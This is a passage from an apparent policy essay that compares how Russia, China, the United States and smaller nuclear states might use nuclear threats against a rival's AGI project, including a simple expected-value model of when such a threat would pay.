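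Specialists disagree about how seriously Beijing takes AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI will change everything. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for research into paths to AGI, but its executive summary doesn't mention AGI. MERICS likewise thinks Beijing cares most about spreading AI through the economy. But Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* cites Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Wire China also considers it a misconception that China isn't "AGI-pilled", and cites the country's newest models.

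Qian's account suggests that Beijing might react late. Many leading Chinese scientists think AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than AI that improves its own software. If Xi's advisers expect this slower route, they might not recognise software-based AGI in America until it was too late to make a threat. But Chinese companies are automating AI research too. MiniMax, a leading developer, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code.

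### Why China can afford to wait

Oscar Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is the most careful assessment of what China would do. Delaney stresses that the size of the gap between American and Chinese AI matters more than which country builds superintelligence first. If the United States built it a week before China, it would gain very little. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its independence and would have no need to attack.

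China is currently staying fairly close to the leader in AI. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model whose weights it has published. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth out of 189 models, according to a commentary by Zhou Li (2026). The main risk to China's strategy of following closely is that it has fewer chips, so it might fall behind during an intelligence explosion even with a stolen copy of the leader's model.

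Delaney also gives reasons why Chinese threats might fail. Washington might take them for bluffs, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Russians call an empty threat a "last Chinese warning", after the hundreds of protests Beijing made about American patrols near Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s. China also seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could be sure was carrying a conventional warhead. It could sabotage a data centre in Texas, but if it fired a missile at one, Washington might think a nuclear attack had begun. China would therefore be more reluctant to go beyond sabotage, though it would be more dangerous if it did.

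China has much better options short of a nuclear threat than Russia does. When Trump raised tariffs in 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products and weapons. In September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing could also blockade Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, though a blockade could start a war.

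Beijing can also raise its concerns directly. At their meeting in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said afterwards that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (ChinaTechNews.com, *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary said the two presidents also agreed in November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

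These talks may achieve nothing. But they let Beijing ask Washington to slow down without threatening it. Moscow has no comparable talks about AI.

### When a threat would pay

A simple model shows which differences between Russia and China matter. Let *p* be the chance that the rival yields to a nuclear threat, and *q* the chance of nuclear war if it refuses. *L* is what the threatening state would lose from the rival's AGI, and *W* is what it would lose in a nuclear war. Ignoring other costs, the threat pays only if

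$$pL > (1-p)\,qW.$$

If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.05, the threat is worth making only if *L* is more than one fifth of *W*. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is unchanged, *L* need only be more than one twentieth of *W*. A government that considered nuclear war ten times as bad as a rival's AGI should therefore make the threat if *p* is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2.

The chance that a rival yields (*p*) and the chance of war if it doesn't (*q*) are linked, because a rival that yields does so out of fear. If Moscow moved warheads out of storage, both would rise. If *q* rose from 5% to 20%, *p* would have to rise from 20% to 50% to keep the break-even point at one fifth. The two can also move in opposite directions. If Americans considered AGI vital, they would be less likely to yield and probably more willing to fight, so the threat would become worse for Moscow.

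*L* is lower for a state that might catch up anyway. In the following example, a permanent gap in AI would be a quarter as bad as nuclear war for either country. All the inputs are invented:

| | Russia | China, if Washington is stubborn | China, if Washington will bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching up without a threat | 5% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected loss, *L* | 0.24*W* | 0.075*W* | 0.075*W* |
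| Chance that Washington yields, *p* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of war if it refuses, *q* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *L* needed for the threat to pay | 0.20*W* | 0.20*W* | 0.05*W* |
| Does the threat pay? | Barely | No | Yes |

Russia has the larger *L*. China may have the larger *p*, because it could offer a mutual pause, which Washington might accept without looking defeated. China would also gain more than Russia from a pause that only the Americans observed, because it could take the lead. Washington knows this and would have a strong reason to refuse.

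It is hard to say which country has the higher *q*. Russia keeps far more warheads ready to fire, so an accident during a crisis seems more likely there. But China may soon be prepared to launch on warning, and it has less experience with false alarms.

The model also leaves out the trade with the United States that a threat could put at risk. China's is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and Russia's only a few billion, so China has much more to lose. A threat also has to be better than sabotage or negotiation, not just doing nothing. When these considerations are included, a nuclear threat looks less attractive to China than to Russia, even if Washington is willing to bargain.

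### Would Russia threaten a Chinese AGI project?

Besides relying on Chinese AI, Russia sells more oil to China than to any other country. Beijing could punish a Russian nuclear threat by buying less oil.

China is better able to retaliate against Russia than against the United States. In July 2026 it tested an older submarine missile, the JL-2, at its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), that is enough to reach Russia from waters near China, but not the continental United States. China has many shorter-range missiles that could also hit Russian cities.

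In a 2001 friendship treaty, extended in 2021, Russia and China promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic missiles at each other. Russia has not promised the United States that it won't use nuclear weapons first.

Still, Moscow doesn't fully trust Beijing. The leaked Russian military files that the Financial Times described in 2024 included exercises for responding to a Chinese invasion. The New York Times reported in 2025 on an internal document in which Russian counterintelligence officers called China "the enemy". China shares a border of over 4,000 kilometres with Russia, so in some ways a Chinese AGI should frighten Moscow more than an American one.

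Russia would probably ask China for access to its AI and try to recruit spies to steal what it didn't get. A nuclear threat would make sense only if China had already cut Russia off and started making demands. Even then, Russia would be giving up its most important partner while still hostile to the West.

### If China were ahead

The United States has a better record with nuclear threats than Russia, with two successes to Moscow's one in Downes and Glaser's list. It has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first and, as Zhao explains, keeps the option for extreme circumstances that threaten its own or its allies' vital interests. Some American officials would surely say that a Chinese AGI was such a circumstance.

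The United States has also considered using force to stop a Chinese technology. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy asked Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. China couldn't have retaliated against the United States at the time, which suggests that the advisers would have been even more cautious if it could.

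One of the most explicit proposals to run a nuclear risk over AI is American, too. In *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, a proposal cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He feared that AI might kill everyone, so he would have applied the same policy to American projects. No government has adopted the idea.

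If the United States fell behind in AI, it could tighten export controls on chips, attack Chinese data centres with malware or spend more on its own AI before threatening nuclear war. It would also expect to catch up, as China does now. The main difference is that many American politicians already describe AI as a race with a single winner, and they might panic if they thought they had lost. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing sees AI this way and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence.

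### The six smaller arsenals

North Korea resembles Russia more than the others do. It has no prospect of building AGI and often threatens nuclear war. Its longest-range missiles could probably reach American cities. A September 2022 law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. Kim Jong Un might therefore warn Washington not to use AI to find and kill him. But a demand to stop an American AI project would be hopeless, because Kim has about 60 warheads and Washington has lived with his threats for years. Hacking is also an easier way for him to benefit from other people's technology. According to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025.

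A small state could still do harm by misreading events. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that deterrence over AI works only if the main governments share certain beliefs about it, and that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". Even if the United States and China agreed on which projects are dangerous, North Korea might mistake an ordinary cyberattack for an attempt to disarm it.

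Pakistan and India are mainly concerned with each other. No missile that Pakistan has tested could reach the United States. If India got AGI, Pakistan would have many of the motives towards India that Russia has towards the United States, and Pakistan has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. But India isn't close to leading in AI, and Pakistan would probably ask China for help before it threatened anyone. India could reach all of China with its longest-range missile, the Agni-V, but it has a no-first-use policy and much more to gain from buying American AI than from threatening a Chinese project.

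Britain and France could do terrible damage to either leader, but neither has much reason to threaten an ally. Britain couldn't easily do so anyway, because its submarines carry missiles from a stock that it shares with the US Navy. France is more independent, with its own missiles and a strong AI company, Mistral. Its doctrine also allows a single nuclear strike as a warning to a country that threatens its vital interests. If the alliance with the United States collapsed, France would be more likely than Britain to make the threat, but it would still be unlikely to do so.

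Israel doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, which makes it awkward to threaten anyone with them. But it is more willing than most states to attack a rival's technology. It bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Each time it used conventional weapons against a country that had no nuclear weapons. It might do the same to a hostile neighbour's data centre, but not to one in the United States or China.

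### Talking, demanding and acting

The ranking depends on how far a government would go:

| Step | Most likely | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Mention nuclear war in connection with a rival's AGI | Russia | North Korea |
| Demand limits on a particular AGI project, by any means | China, or the United States if China led | Russia |
| Attach a nuclear threat to that demand | Russia, or the United States if China led | China |
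| Use nuclear weapons because the rival refused | Nobody is likely to | Unclear |

Russia is the most likely to talk about nuclear war over AGI, because it has little to lose by doing so and Medvedev already talks about nuclear war so often. China is more likely than Russia to make a detailed demand, because it knows more about frontier AI, talks to Washington about it and can offer something in exchange. If Beijing did add a nuclear threat, Washington should probably worry more than if Moscow did, because Beijing would be breaking with sixty years of restraint.

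The ranking of states is much less certain for nuclear use than for nuclear threats. Nuclear use over AGI is more plausible in a war that began for another reason. Delaney notes that attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. In such a war both sides would have an ordinary military reason to hit data centres, and China could end up attacking them with missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, without ever having threatened nuclear war over AGI. Russia has no dispute with the United States as closely tied to the supply of AI chips as the one over Taiwan.
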